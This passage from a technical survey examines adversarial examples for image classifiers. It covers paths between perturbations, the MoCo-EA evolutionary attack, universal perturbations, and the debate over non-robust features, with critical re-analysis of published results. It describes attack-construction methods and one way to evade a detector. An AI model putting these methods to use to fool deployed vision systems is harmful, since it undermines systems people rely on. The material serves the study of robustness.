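Vrabel and colleagues suspect that high dimension alone makes such inputs likely to be connected, even in an untrained network. They imagine input space divided into small cubes, each of which independently gives the desired output with some probability. With 3,072 dimensions, a cube shares a face with 6,144 others. If 1% of cubes give the desired output, a path can still continue from each one into about 61 neighbours. They joined two synthetic inputs of an untrained ResNet18 by a path of four straight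 pieces with loss below 0.001. But they present the general claim as a conjecture, because the outputs for neighbouring inputs are not independent in a real network.

They also used the barriers to detect attacks. Their detector measures the loss along the line from a suspicious image to a reference image of its predicted class, then compares that curve with the curves of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 it was 93.7% accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for small perturbations, but only 69.8% against FGSM. Blind spots suggest that an attacker might evade the detector by looking for a perturbation with no barrier between it and the reference image.

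### A curve between two perturbations

Kim and colleagues also replaced the straight line with a curve and adjusted it to keep the loss high. The curve is a quadratic Bézier curve, which has two ends and one control point that bends it:

B(t) = (1 − t)²·δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·δ_c + t²·δ₂

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the two known perturbations, δ_c is the control point, and t runs from 0 to 1. The control point starts at the midpoint of δ₁ and δ₂, so the curve starts as the straight line between them. An optimiser then moves the control point for 30 steps to raise the average loss at 20 random points on the curve. Any point outside the budget is projected back onto it before being passed to the network.

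Kim and colleagues tried this in three settings, each with 25 cases per dataset:

- **Setting A:** both perturbations come from one image, and the curve has to fool the network on that image.
- **Setting B:** the perturbations come from two images of the same class (two cats), and every point on the curve should work on both.
- **Setting C:** the same, but the images come from different classes (a cat and a dog).

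They tested 50 points on each finished curve, excluding the endpoints. The table gives the average percentage of points that fooled the network on the image in setting A, and on both images at once in settings B and C. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18.

| Setting | Norm | CIFAR-10, curve | ImageNet, curve | ImageNet, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ℓ∞ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A | ℓ2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
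| A | ℓ1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| B | ℓ∞ | 97.0 | 98.9 | 35.0 |
| B | ℓ2 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 37.4 |
| B | ℓ1 | 62.3 | 99.7 | 29.0 |
| C | ℓ∞ | 96.0 | 99.0 | 33.5 |
| C | ℓ2 | 94.9 | 98.6 | 35.1 |
| C | ℓ1 | 77.9 | 99.8 | 11.8 |

Bending the path between two perturbations of the same image hardly matters. It makes a large difference only when a single perturbation has to fool the network on two images. Kim and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the ImageNet columns that bending the path matters and that connectivity isn't a trivial result of interpolation.

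Even there, the low straight-line figures don't indicate a barrier. In setting B under ℓ∞, 66.9% of the points on the line worked on the first image and 68.0% on the second. If the first perturbation works until about two thirds of the way along, and the second starts to work about one third of the way along, both work in the middle third. In that case 34.9% of the points should work on both images, and Kim and colleagues measured 35.0%. So nearly every point on the line fooled the network on at least one of the images.

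The 99% on the curves also probably comes from a δ_c much larger than the budget, rather than from a connected family. At t = 0.02, the first point tested, the formula gives δ₁ a weight of 96%, δ_c a weight of 4% and δ₂ almost none. The averages imply that in setting B under ℓ∞, this point still worked on the second image in at least 70% of the pairs. On the straight line, the second image needed a mixture with about a third of δ₂. For δ_c to contribute as much at a weight of 4%, it has to be roughly eight times as large as the budget.

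The published procedure allows this because it projects the points on the curve but not the control point. The optimiser can move each pixel value by about 0.01 per step, while the ImageNet budget is only 0.016. If every value of the control point were eight times the budget, the projection would turn about three quarters of the curve into exactly the same perturbation. The curves in settings B and C may therefore consist mostly of one perturbation that works on both images, with a short segment connecting it to each end. Such perturbations are unsurprising given Fort's multi-attacks, although his perturbations were larger.

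The ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 fit this reading. The 62.3% average in setting B has a standard deviation of 46.6 points, close to the largest possible for percentages with that mean, so most curves must have worked almost everywhere or almost nowhere. This would happen if the optimiser found a perturbation that worked on both images for some curves but not for others. A barrier in the middle of each curve would have produced many intermediate scores.

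If all 50 points tested on an optimised path fool the classifier, the two perturbations at its ends very probably belong to one connected set of adversarial examples. The classifier's answer could still change between the tested points. Dimitrov and colleagues proved that every point in their boxes is adversarial, and a box contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so every point on that segment is adversarial too.

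Finding a path also doesn't show how wide the adversarial region around it is. The path could run through a broad region or a very narrow one surrounded by correctly classified points, and the optimiser looks for any path that works, even an untypical one. The straight lines in setting A are better evidence about the region because nobody tuned their points. A failed search doesn't show that two perturbations are disconnected, because a curve with one control point can take only a limited range of shapes and may miss a path that exists. To separate the two perturbations, correctly classified points would have to form an unbroken barrier across the whole ball, as the slab does in the three-class example.

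### Do intermediate points transfer better?

Kim and colleagues claim that points along an optimised curve transfer better than its endpoints, meaning they fool the same network on more images that weren't used to make them. Their main measure, path success, counts an image as fooled if any of the 50 points on the curve works on it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, in setting A, path success is 34.7%, while a single endpoint fools 20.3% of images on average.

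The curve gets 50 tries per image and an endpoint gets only one, so comparing single points is fairer. Kim and colleagues report that an average of 12.7 of the 50 points fooled the network per image. A typical point on the curve therefore fooled the network on about 25% of the images, five percentage points more than a typical endpoint. In settings B and C, the typical point reached 29% and 28%, against 20% and 22% for the endpoints.

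The gain under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 is therefore much smaller than the headline suggests. Under ℓ2, it is less than one percentage point in every setting. On ImageNet, neither endpoints nor curve points transferred to more than about 2% of the images on average.

The gain may not come from the curve either. Each endpoint took 40 steps of PGD, while the curve took 30 more steps with 20 points each, or 600 additional gradient evaluations. In settings B and C, those steps also used a second image. To isolate the curve's effect, one would have to optimize a single perturbation with the same computation and images, then compare how well it transfers. Kim and colleagues don't report such a test.

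The same problem affects their largest improvements, which came from requiring the curve to also fool the network on auxiliary images, meaning additional images from the same class or classes. With 25 auxiliary images in setting A, path success rose from 32.4% to 58.2%, and the number of test images (apparently out of 100) on which the average point fooled the network rose from 26 to 54. But a perturbation optimized to fool the network on 25 other cat images should work better on new cat images, whether or not it lies on a curve.

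### Recombination by search

Attackers can also combine known perturbations without following a path. An evolutionary attack keeps a population of perturbations and scores each by how far it lowers the network's confidence in the true label. It mixes pairs of high-scoring perturbations (crossover), adds random noise to some of the offspring (mutation), and repeats the process with the best. GenAttack, a well-known example that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2019, works without gradients. So does POBA-GA, a genetic attack from the same year that uses probabilities to guide its search.

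In the version of crossover that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, the child takes each pixel value from either parent with equal probability. They argue that this breaks up the spatial structure of good perturbations, so the child of two successful parents may no longer fool the network.

A linear classifier wouldn't have this problem. With crossover, each child is the midpoint of its two parents plus half the difference between them, with a random sign for each pixel value. The random part has little effect because, in thousands of dimensions, it has almost no component along the gradient. A child of two successful parents is therefore almost always about as good as their average.

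If crossover destroys successful perturbations, the cause must be the network's non-linearity, such as its sensitivity to patterns across neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. The linear picture suggests instead that these attacks are slow because random mixing makes very little progress along the gradient in each generation.

The boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, often one well outside any reasonable perturbation budget. At each step it tries a small random move sideways, followed by a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the classifier is still wrong. It needs only the predicted label. A successful run leaves a chain of mislabelled images from the starting image to one within the budget, so the attack relies on the kind of connection that Fawzi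 and colleagues found. However, the steps are discrete and could jump over a thin gap of correctly labelled images.

MoCo-EA, the attack that gives the paper by Kim and colleagues its name, replaces element-wise crossover with a Bézier curve. For each pair of parents it does the following:

1. Put the control point at the midpoint of the parents.
2. Take five gradient steps to raise the loss at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
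3. Take the best point from each half of the curve as a child, and project both children back into the budget.

On ordinary networks using CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the traditional attack succeeded on 93.3% of images after an average of 368 generations, while MoCo-EA succeeded on every image after an average of 1.7. Under ℓ2, the traditional attack succeeded on 6.7% of images and MoCo-EA on 100%.

The comparison is weak evidence about connectivity, because MoCo-EA uses gradients and the traditional attack does not. With the default population of 30, one round of Bézier crossover takes 225 gradient evaluations. A run of PGD with 40 steps takes 40, and PGD was strong enough to produce the perturbations for the curves on the same networks. On ImageNet under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, MoCo-EA needed exactly one round for every image.

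MoCo-EA only combines perturbations that have failed, never two adversarial examples, because it checks the population before each round of crossover and stops as soon as any perturbation succeeds. It is therefore closer to a set of short gradient attacks, each starting midway between two failed perturbations, than to a walk through a connected adversarial region.

### MoCo-EA against AutoAttack

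The harder test is against strong gradient attacks on a network trained to resist them. The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, the FAB attack, and the black-box Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers with published defences, and it lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

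Kim and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet50 on the 8,703 CIFAR-10 test images that it classified correctly. MoCo-EA, their evolutionary search, succeeded on 40.5%, AutoAttack on 40.3% and plain PGD on 39.6%. The gap between MoCo-EA and AutoAttack is about 17 images, effectively a tie. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, MoCo-EA succeeded on 47 of 100 images, Adaptive AutoAttack on 43 and AutoAttack on 38, but the sample is too small to establish much of a lead. Neither result suggests that the evolutionary search finds a large set of adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

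MoCo-EA had a clear lead only in a test with broken gradients. Kim and colleagues rounded every pixel value to the nearest fifth before passing the image to a CIFAR-10 network. This rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of the images, PGD on 13.5% and AutoAttack on 0.0%.

The last figure is hard to believe. Croce and Hein included Square Attack because it works differently from the gradient attacks, and an attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't fail completely when they vanish. In the same test on ImageNet, AutoAttack did as well as PGD, with 17% each. A faulty set-up on CIFAR-10 seems more likely than a defence that stops all four attacks on all 7,510 images.

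Curved paths can't explain MoCo-EA's lead here either, because where the gradient is zero, the control point stays at the midpoint and the Bézier curve is the straight line between the parents. The success must come from mixing, mutation and selection, the ordinary parts of the evolutionary search. Kim and colleagues leave out the natural comparison, which would be the traditional evolutionary attack on the same rounded images.

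## Do perturbations found on different inputs share structure?

Fort's multi-attacks showed that one perturbation can fool a network on many images. But Fort fitted each perturbation to the images it had to fool, so the perturbation could have contained a separate part for each image. A perturbation that also works on images not used to make it is better evidence that different images share adversarial directions.

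### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single perturbation v that stays within a budget and changes the predicted label of most images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

1. Add v to the image. If the network's label has already changed, go on to the next image.
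2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push that takes the altered image over the decision boundary.
3. Add this push to v.
4. If v is now over budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the budget. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping every value to between −ε and ε.

Changing v to fool the classifier on one image can stop it from working on another, so the algorithm makes several passes over the set and stops when v works on a chosen share of the images. It computes each change from the current v, adding only what is still needed for that image, and the result works far better than a sum of perturbations computed separately. The algorithm looks for any universal perturbation within the size limit, not the smallest one.

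With 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the fooling rates on 50,000 unseen ImageNet images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, almost the same as on the training images. The fooling rate differs from an error rate because it counts every change of label, including changes to images that the network had already mislabelled. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the perturbation still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the unseen images.

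The drop with 500 images mostly reflects the algorithm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, used gradient steps to raise the average loss over the training images. Before each step, they slightly adjusted both the network's weights and the images to lower the loss, so that the perturbation had to work under harder conditions. Their method, DM-UAP, needs far fewer images to reach a high fooling rate:

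| Network | Original algorithm, 10,000 images (2016) | Original algorithm, 500 images (2025 re-run) | DM-UAP, 500 images | DM-UAP, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 15.9% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 26.7% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 26.1% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 18.0% | 83.9% | 92.9% |

The re-run may understate the original algorithm's performance, since with 10,000 images it reached only 55.0% on GoogLeNet, compared with the 78.9% reported in 2016. Even so, 500 images contain most of the information needed to fool these networks on the other 50,000.

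### Why the unseen images matter

Success on the training images alone would prove much less, because the perturbation was allowed to be much longer than the distance to the decision boundary. In the ℓ2 version of the experiment, its length was 2,000, about 4% of the average length of an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images, and that this is roughly √d times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. Since d is about 150,000, the boundary is about 50 away.

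If boundaries were flat, a perturbation of length 2,000 could cross (2,000/50)² = 1,600 of them, even if they were all at right angles to one another, because it could be the sum of 1,600 unrelated pushes of length 50. On new images, such a perturbation should do no better than random noise. Random vectors of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of the images, while the universal perturbation fooled it on about 85%.

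The same arithmetic shows that the universal perturbation needs to resemble the shortest perturbation for any one image only slightly. It needs a component of 50 towards that image's boundary, a fortieth of its length, so the angle between the two perturbations can be as large as 88.6 degrees. The angle between random vectors in this many dimensions is usually even closer to 90 degrees, but the small difference is enough for the universal perturbation to reach the boundary.

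On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation moved most images to a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. But a linear classifier with many classes would also have dominant labels, because adding a perturbation v changes the score of class k by wₖ·v, whatever the image. If one class's score rises enough relative to the others, every image ends up in that class. A single perturbation could therefore fool a linear classifier on every image not already in that class, which is 99.9% of images if there are 1,000 balanced classes.

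### Different vectors, similar patterns

Universal perturbations are not unique. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images in five different ways, their algorithm returned five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. Any two of them were at least 84 degrees apart, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used PGD to make targeted universal perturbations, which cause a classifier to assign images to one chosen class, for a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet categories. For the target "feline", different random starts produced similar-looking perturbations. When they added a penalty to make the perturbations more diverse, similar patterns still appeared, but in different places. They doubt that the inner product of pixel values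 is the right measure of similarity.

Both findings can be true because the inner product compares two perturbations pixel by pixel. If we shift a pattern of regular stripes by a quarter of its period, it looks the same, but its inner product with the original is zero.

Universal perturbations do tolerate shifts. Park and colleagues moved perturbations sideways and up or down, wrapping them around at the edges. Perturbations made for a single image fell to the chance rate of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept some of their effect. They sketch an explanation in two steps:

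1. A shifted photograph is just another plausible photograph, so a universal perturbation should work on it too.
2. If the network gives roughly the same answer when everything in its input moves together, we can shift the altered photograph back. This restores the original photograph, but with a shifted perturbation on top, and the network should still be wrong.

The first step fails for a perturbation made for one image, because that perturbation need not work on a shifted copy of the image. The argument also implies that a universal perturbation comes with a family of shifted copies, many of which could be nearly at right angles to it.

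The inner product also gives parts of the perturbation that matter very little the same weight as the rest. Park and colleagues cut out random 80 × 80 pixel patches and tested each alone. The most effective patches were the ones that looked most like the target class, such as a faint bird's head. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the less effective patches had norms similar to those of the most effective ones. So if two perturbations were identical on the most effective tenth of the image and unrelated elsewhere, their inner product would be only about 0.1.

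The target class may also explain some of the disagreement. When Park and colleagues trained a network on finer labels and targeted six kinds of bird, they got six visibly different patterns. The 2016 perturbations had no fixed target, so different shuffles could have led to different dominant labels.

The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that their five perturbations "exhibit a similar pattern", and an inner product of 0.1 is well above the value for two random directions in 150,000 dimensions, which is typically about 0.003. Park and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. A better test would shift one perturbation to every possible position and record its highest inner product with the other.

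### The singular-value test

Universal perturbations could exist because the decision boundaries near different images face in a limited number of directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet. The smallest perturbation r(x) for an image meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the direction in which the boundary faces at that point, called its normal. They scaled each r(x) to length 1 and made these normals the columns of a matrix:

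N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖, …, r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

A singular value decomposition finds the orthogonal directions s₁, s₂, … that best summarise the columns. The first is the direction along which the normals have the largest total squared component, the second is the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The singular value σᵢ measures how much of the normals lies along sᵢ:

σᵢ² = (sᵢ·n₁)² + … + (sᵢ·nₙ)²

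Here n₁, …, nₙ are the columns of N. Each column has length 1, so the squared singular values sum to n. For a two-class linear classifier, every normal lies along one line, so σ₁² equals n and the other singular values are zero. If the normals were unrelated, this sum would be spread over many directions, and the singular values would fall slowly.

On CaffeNet, the singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix with random columns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they hadn't used for the decomposition. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of those images, compared with 10% for ordinary random vectors of the same length.

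Flat boundaries would give a similar figure. A random vector of length 2,000 in a space of 100 dimensions typically has a component of about 200 along any fixed direction. If every boundary's normal lay within that space and every boundary were 50 away from its image, adding the vector would push about 40% of images across their boundaries. The rate can't average more than half under these assumptions, because a random vector is as likely to push an image away from its boundary as towards it. The universal perturbation does better because the algorithm chooses its direction instead of drawing it at random.

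The shared space also helps explain why universal perturbations are so diverse. Two random unit vectors in a space of m dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 1/√m, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions. So perturbations can come from the same small space and work for the same reason, yet be nearly at right angles to each other. This is one reason fine-tuning a network on a few universal perturbations leaves it vulnerable to others.

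However, images share more structure than the normals capture. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) built a second space from the directions in which the boundary curves most strongly, on average, around 100 training images. Random vectors from this space fooled LeNet, a small convolutional network, on nearly 85% of unseen CIFAR-10 images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm did and many more than random vectors from the space of normals. The perturbations they display from this space again have inner products below 0.1.

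A curved boundary can remove the limit of one half. If the boundary bends around the image, both v and −v can work, because moving far enough in either direction crosses it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, reports that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in the shared directions of high curvature.

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the singular-value test on MNIST, with FGSM perturbations as the columns. Random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled an ordinary network on 36% of the digits on average, but fooled an adversarially trained network on only 1.7%. The singular values also fell more slowly for the adversarially trained network.

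Gupta and colleagues conclude that perturbations for different inputs share no direction on the adversarially trained network. The 1.7% figure is weak support for this, because such a network resists most perturbations of this size, even ones made for the digit they are added to. The slower fall of the singular values is better evidence, but it suggests only that the perturbations share less structure.

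### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

A universal perturbation doesn't have to come from perturbations of individual images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, made theirs without using labels or decision boundaries. They chose one hidden layer of the network and looked for the perturbation that disturbs its output most. For a small perturbation r, the output changes by approximately J(x)r, where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each output value of the layer changes with each pixel value. Over a batch of images x₁, …, x_b, they maximised

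‖J(x₁)r‖_q^q + … + ‖J(x_b)r‖_q^q, with ‖r‖_∞ = 10

Here ‖·‖_q raises the absolute values to the power q, adds them up and takes the q-th root. With q = 2 and an ℓ2 budget, the answer would be the first singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked vertically. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10, which gives more weight to the largest changes.

Storing one such stack for VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so they used a power method, which only needs products of the matrix with vectors. Each round has four steps:

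1. Multiply r by the stacked Jacobians to get the changes in the layer's output.
2. Raise each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign, so that the largest changes dominate.
3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobians to translate the result back into pixel values.
4. Keep only the sign of each pixel value, and use this pattern as the next r.

After the last round, they scaled the pattern so that every pixel value changes by the full budget ε, as in FGSM. FGSM is a special case of this method, with a single image and with the loss in place of the hidden layer.

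With the same 64 images for every network, the best layer gave fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50 across the 50,000 validation images. On VGG-19, 16 images were enough for 56%. Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran the 2016 algorithm with 128 images and got roughly 20%.

Layers near the input generally gave the best perturbations, which may be why so few images were enough. A network's first convolution is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every image, and one image would be enough to find the singular vector. A few layers further on, the Jacobians differ between images but may still have a lot in common. The perturbations look like dense patterns of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they work by disrupting the edge detection that most image networks learn. This explanation would fit their finding that the VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-16 more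 often than VGG-16's own did.

The size of the singular value is a poor guide to the fooling rate, though. On VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of another but a slightly lower fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets find a rough match when they compare whole networks, but across the four layers they list for both VGG networks, VGG-16 has the larger singular values and VGG-19 has the highest fooling rate. A large change in an early layer doesn't necessarily change the network's prediction.

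*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) adapts the method to produce sparse perturbations, which leave many pixels unchanged. It reports that these also transfer well between models.

### One perturbation per class

Finding a perturbation doesn't require even a small batch of images. Fast Feature Fool, which *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes as the first attack to use no dataset, over-saturates the features in several layers at once. Gupta and colleagues also avoided optimisation by computing perturbations directly from the network's weights. However, their method needs a separate perturbation for each class, so the attacker has to know the class of the image.

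They began with a linear classifier that has weights wₖ for each class k. To move an input from class j to class t under an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation is ε·sign(wₜ − wⱼ). They made two approximations to turn this into one perturbation per class for a deep network. The first was to replace the target class t with the average of all the other classes, since the best target differs from image to image. The second was to remove the network's activation functions and replace max-pooling with average-pooling, which makes the whole network linear. If uₖ is the resulting weight vector for class k, and there are K classes, the perturbation for class j is

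ε · sign( Σ_{i≠j} uᵢ/(K − 1) − uⱼ )

At ε = 10/255, these perturbations had average fooling rates between 34% on ResNet-50 and 52% on VGG-F, against 8% to 10% for random perturbations. Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each approximation costs:

| Perturbation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for each image, nearest class as target | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
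| Made for each image, average of other classes as target | 81.5% | 83.9% | 96.2% |
| Same for the whole class, from the linear network | 87.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% |

On ImageNet, the choice of target hardly mattered, and nearly all of the loss in effectiveness came from ignoring how the network's activations respond to the particular image. About half of the images that an image-specific perturbation can cause the network to misclassify are therefore also vulnerable to one computed for their whole class. This is a low estimate of what the class shares, because the linear network is only a rough approximation and the perturbation wasn't optimised on real images.

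The fooling rate varied widely between classes. On VGG-16, it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. The rates for a given class on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differed by only 11 percentage points on average, which is a close match given that each rate is based on only 50 validation images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that some classes are inherently harder to fool with universal perturbations.

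Class-wise perturbations would work best if the boundary between two classes were flat, because it would then face the same way near every image. Gupta and colleagues tested for flatness on MNIST by fitting a flat surface to points on each boundary between two digits. The surface matched the points closely (a predicted R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of the 81 boundaries they fitted, but for none of those on an adversarially trained network. They located the points using FGSM, so the test covers only the parts of the boundary that this attack reaches.

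### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Vision transformers process images differently, and *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that recent studies have found that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limits when used on transformers.

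Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite direction, using universal perturbations made on four transformers to attack five convolutional networks. The average fooling rates were between 40% and 55%. When they used 10,000 images to make a perturbation on one of the convolutional networks, it fooled the other four at average rates of 56% to 69%. So the two kinds of network share some adversarial structure, but apparently less than convolutional networks share with one another. These results don't measure how easily a universal perturbation fools a transformer.

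There is less evidence on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) targets the part of the model that processes the image. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that no earlier work had tested universal attacks on driving systems built on such models. It still calls universality a fundamental property of adversarial examples rather than a product of particular architectures, citing the success of universal perturbations in object detection and image segmentation. Those results show that universal perturbations extend to other vision tasks, but they provide little evidence about vision-language models.

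## Why do perturbations share structure, and do all of them?

Universal perturbations fool networks even on images outside the set used to compute them, so different images must share some adversarial directions. Any explanation of this must also allow for the fact that adversarial examples often transfer between networks but many do not, and that some fool only one network.

Perturbations may share structure for two main reasons. The data may contain fragile patterns that every accurate network learns, or the structure may come from the way networks store information. Both could be true.

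### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

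For example, suppose each image has two independent, normally distributed features. The first averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. On its own, the first feature gives the right class 84% of the time and the second gives it 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 400. A typical positive image then scores

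1 × 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5

If an attacker lowers the second feature by 0.02, the score falls to −3 and the answer is wrong. The same tiny change works on most positive images and on any other classifier that uses the second feature. This would explain both universal perturbations and transfer.

To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could teach the right classes. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be given an invisible perturbation and the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

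With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. To a person, the labels in the new training set look random, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

The perturbations might also have slightly changed some robust features, which would help the new network. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement showing that this effect accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. They also ran a version of the experiment in which the effect is much less of a concern. In that version the target depends on the original class, so every dog, for example, is labelled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network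 still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, so the non-robust features outweighed the visible content of the image in many cases.

One objection is that the new network merely copies the old one, which determined every perturbation. In a published exchange, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. The new network therefore can't be reproducing the old one's weights and must be learning the features that the old one used, which is what they set out to show.

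They also linked the result to transfer by training five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50, with targets that depended on the original class. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, although five architectures are a small sample.

### Can we remove non-robust features from the data?

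If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, a network trained on data without them should be robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build such data using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values as for the training image. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The adjusted image should contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses, and any other features in it should be unrelated to the label.

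Ordinary training on these images produced only limited robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on these images had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it had 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

This gap has prompted doubts about the whole account. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) interpreted it as a sign that robust features alone aren't enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new network had learned non-robust features again, because at 8/255 most of the successful attacks on it also changed the answers of separately trained copies.

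They explain this by arguing that robust and non-robust features can't be cleanly separated, since a robust feature may be made up of many non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that both kinds rely on the same underlying patterns. If so, the dataset alone doesn't determine which features a network learns, and "non-robust" describes how a network uses a pattern as much as the pattern itself.

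### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples carry useful features, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He calls these "bugs", meaning errors of a particular classifier rather than properties of the data.

The attack needs the target network and several copies trained from different random starts. It perturbs the image so that the target network moves towards the wrong class while the copies keep giving the original one. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt both kinds of training set on CIFAR-10, relabelling each image as its target class:

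| Perturbations in the training set | Choice of target | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | Random | 62.0% |
| Ordinary PGD | Fixed by the original class | 33.4% |
| Made not to transfer | Random | 11.3% |
| Made not to transfer | Fixed by the original class | 7.8% |

A random guess is right 10% of the time, so the new network learned almost nothing from the perturbations that don't transfer. This also counts against the copying objection, because the old network's predictions matched nearly all the labels in these sets too.

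So one network can have both kinds of adversarial example, and they can surround the same image. This doesn't require two separate flaws, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose the attacked classifier and one copy are both linear, each has its boundary at distance m from the input, and their weight vectors are at an angle θ. A perturbation at right angles to the copy's weights leaves the copy's score exactly as it was. The best perturbation of this kind still moves the input towards the attacked classifier's boundary, at a rate of sin θ per unit of length. It therefore succeeds at length

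m / sin θ

If the weight vectors of two linear classifiers are 60 degrees apart, the shortest perturbation that fools one without affecting the other is only 15% longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation. To leave more copies of the classifier unaffected, the perturbation has to be at right angles to all their weight vectors, which is still possible if each classifier's weights combine a shared part with a random part of its own. An attack transfers if it follows the shared part but not if it follows the random part. An ordinary gradient attack uses both, so it partially transfers.

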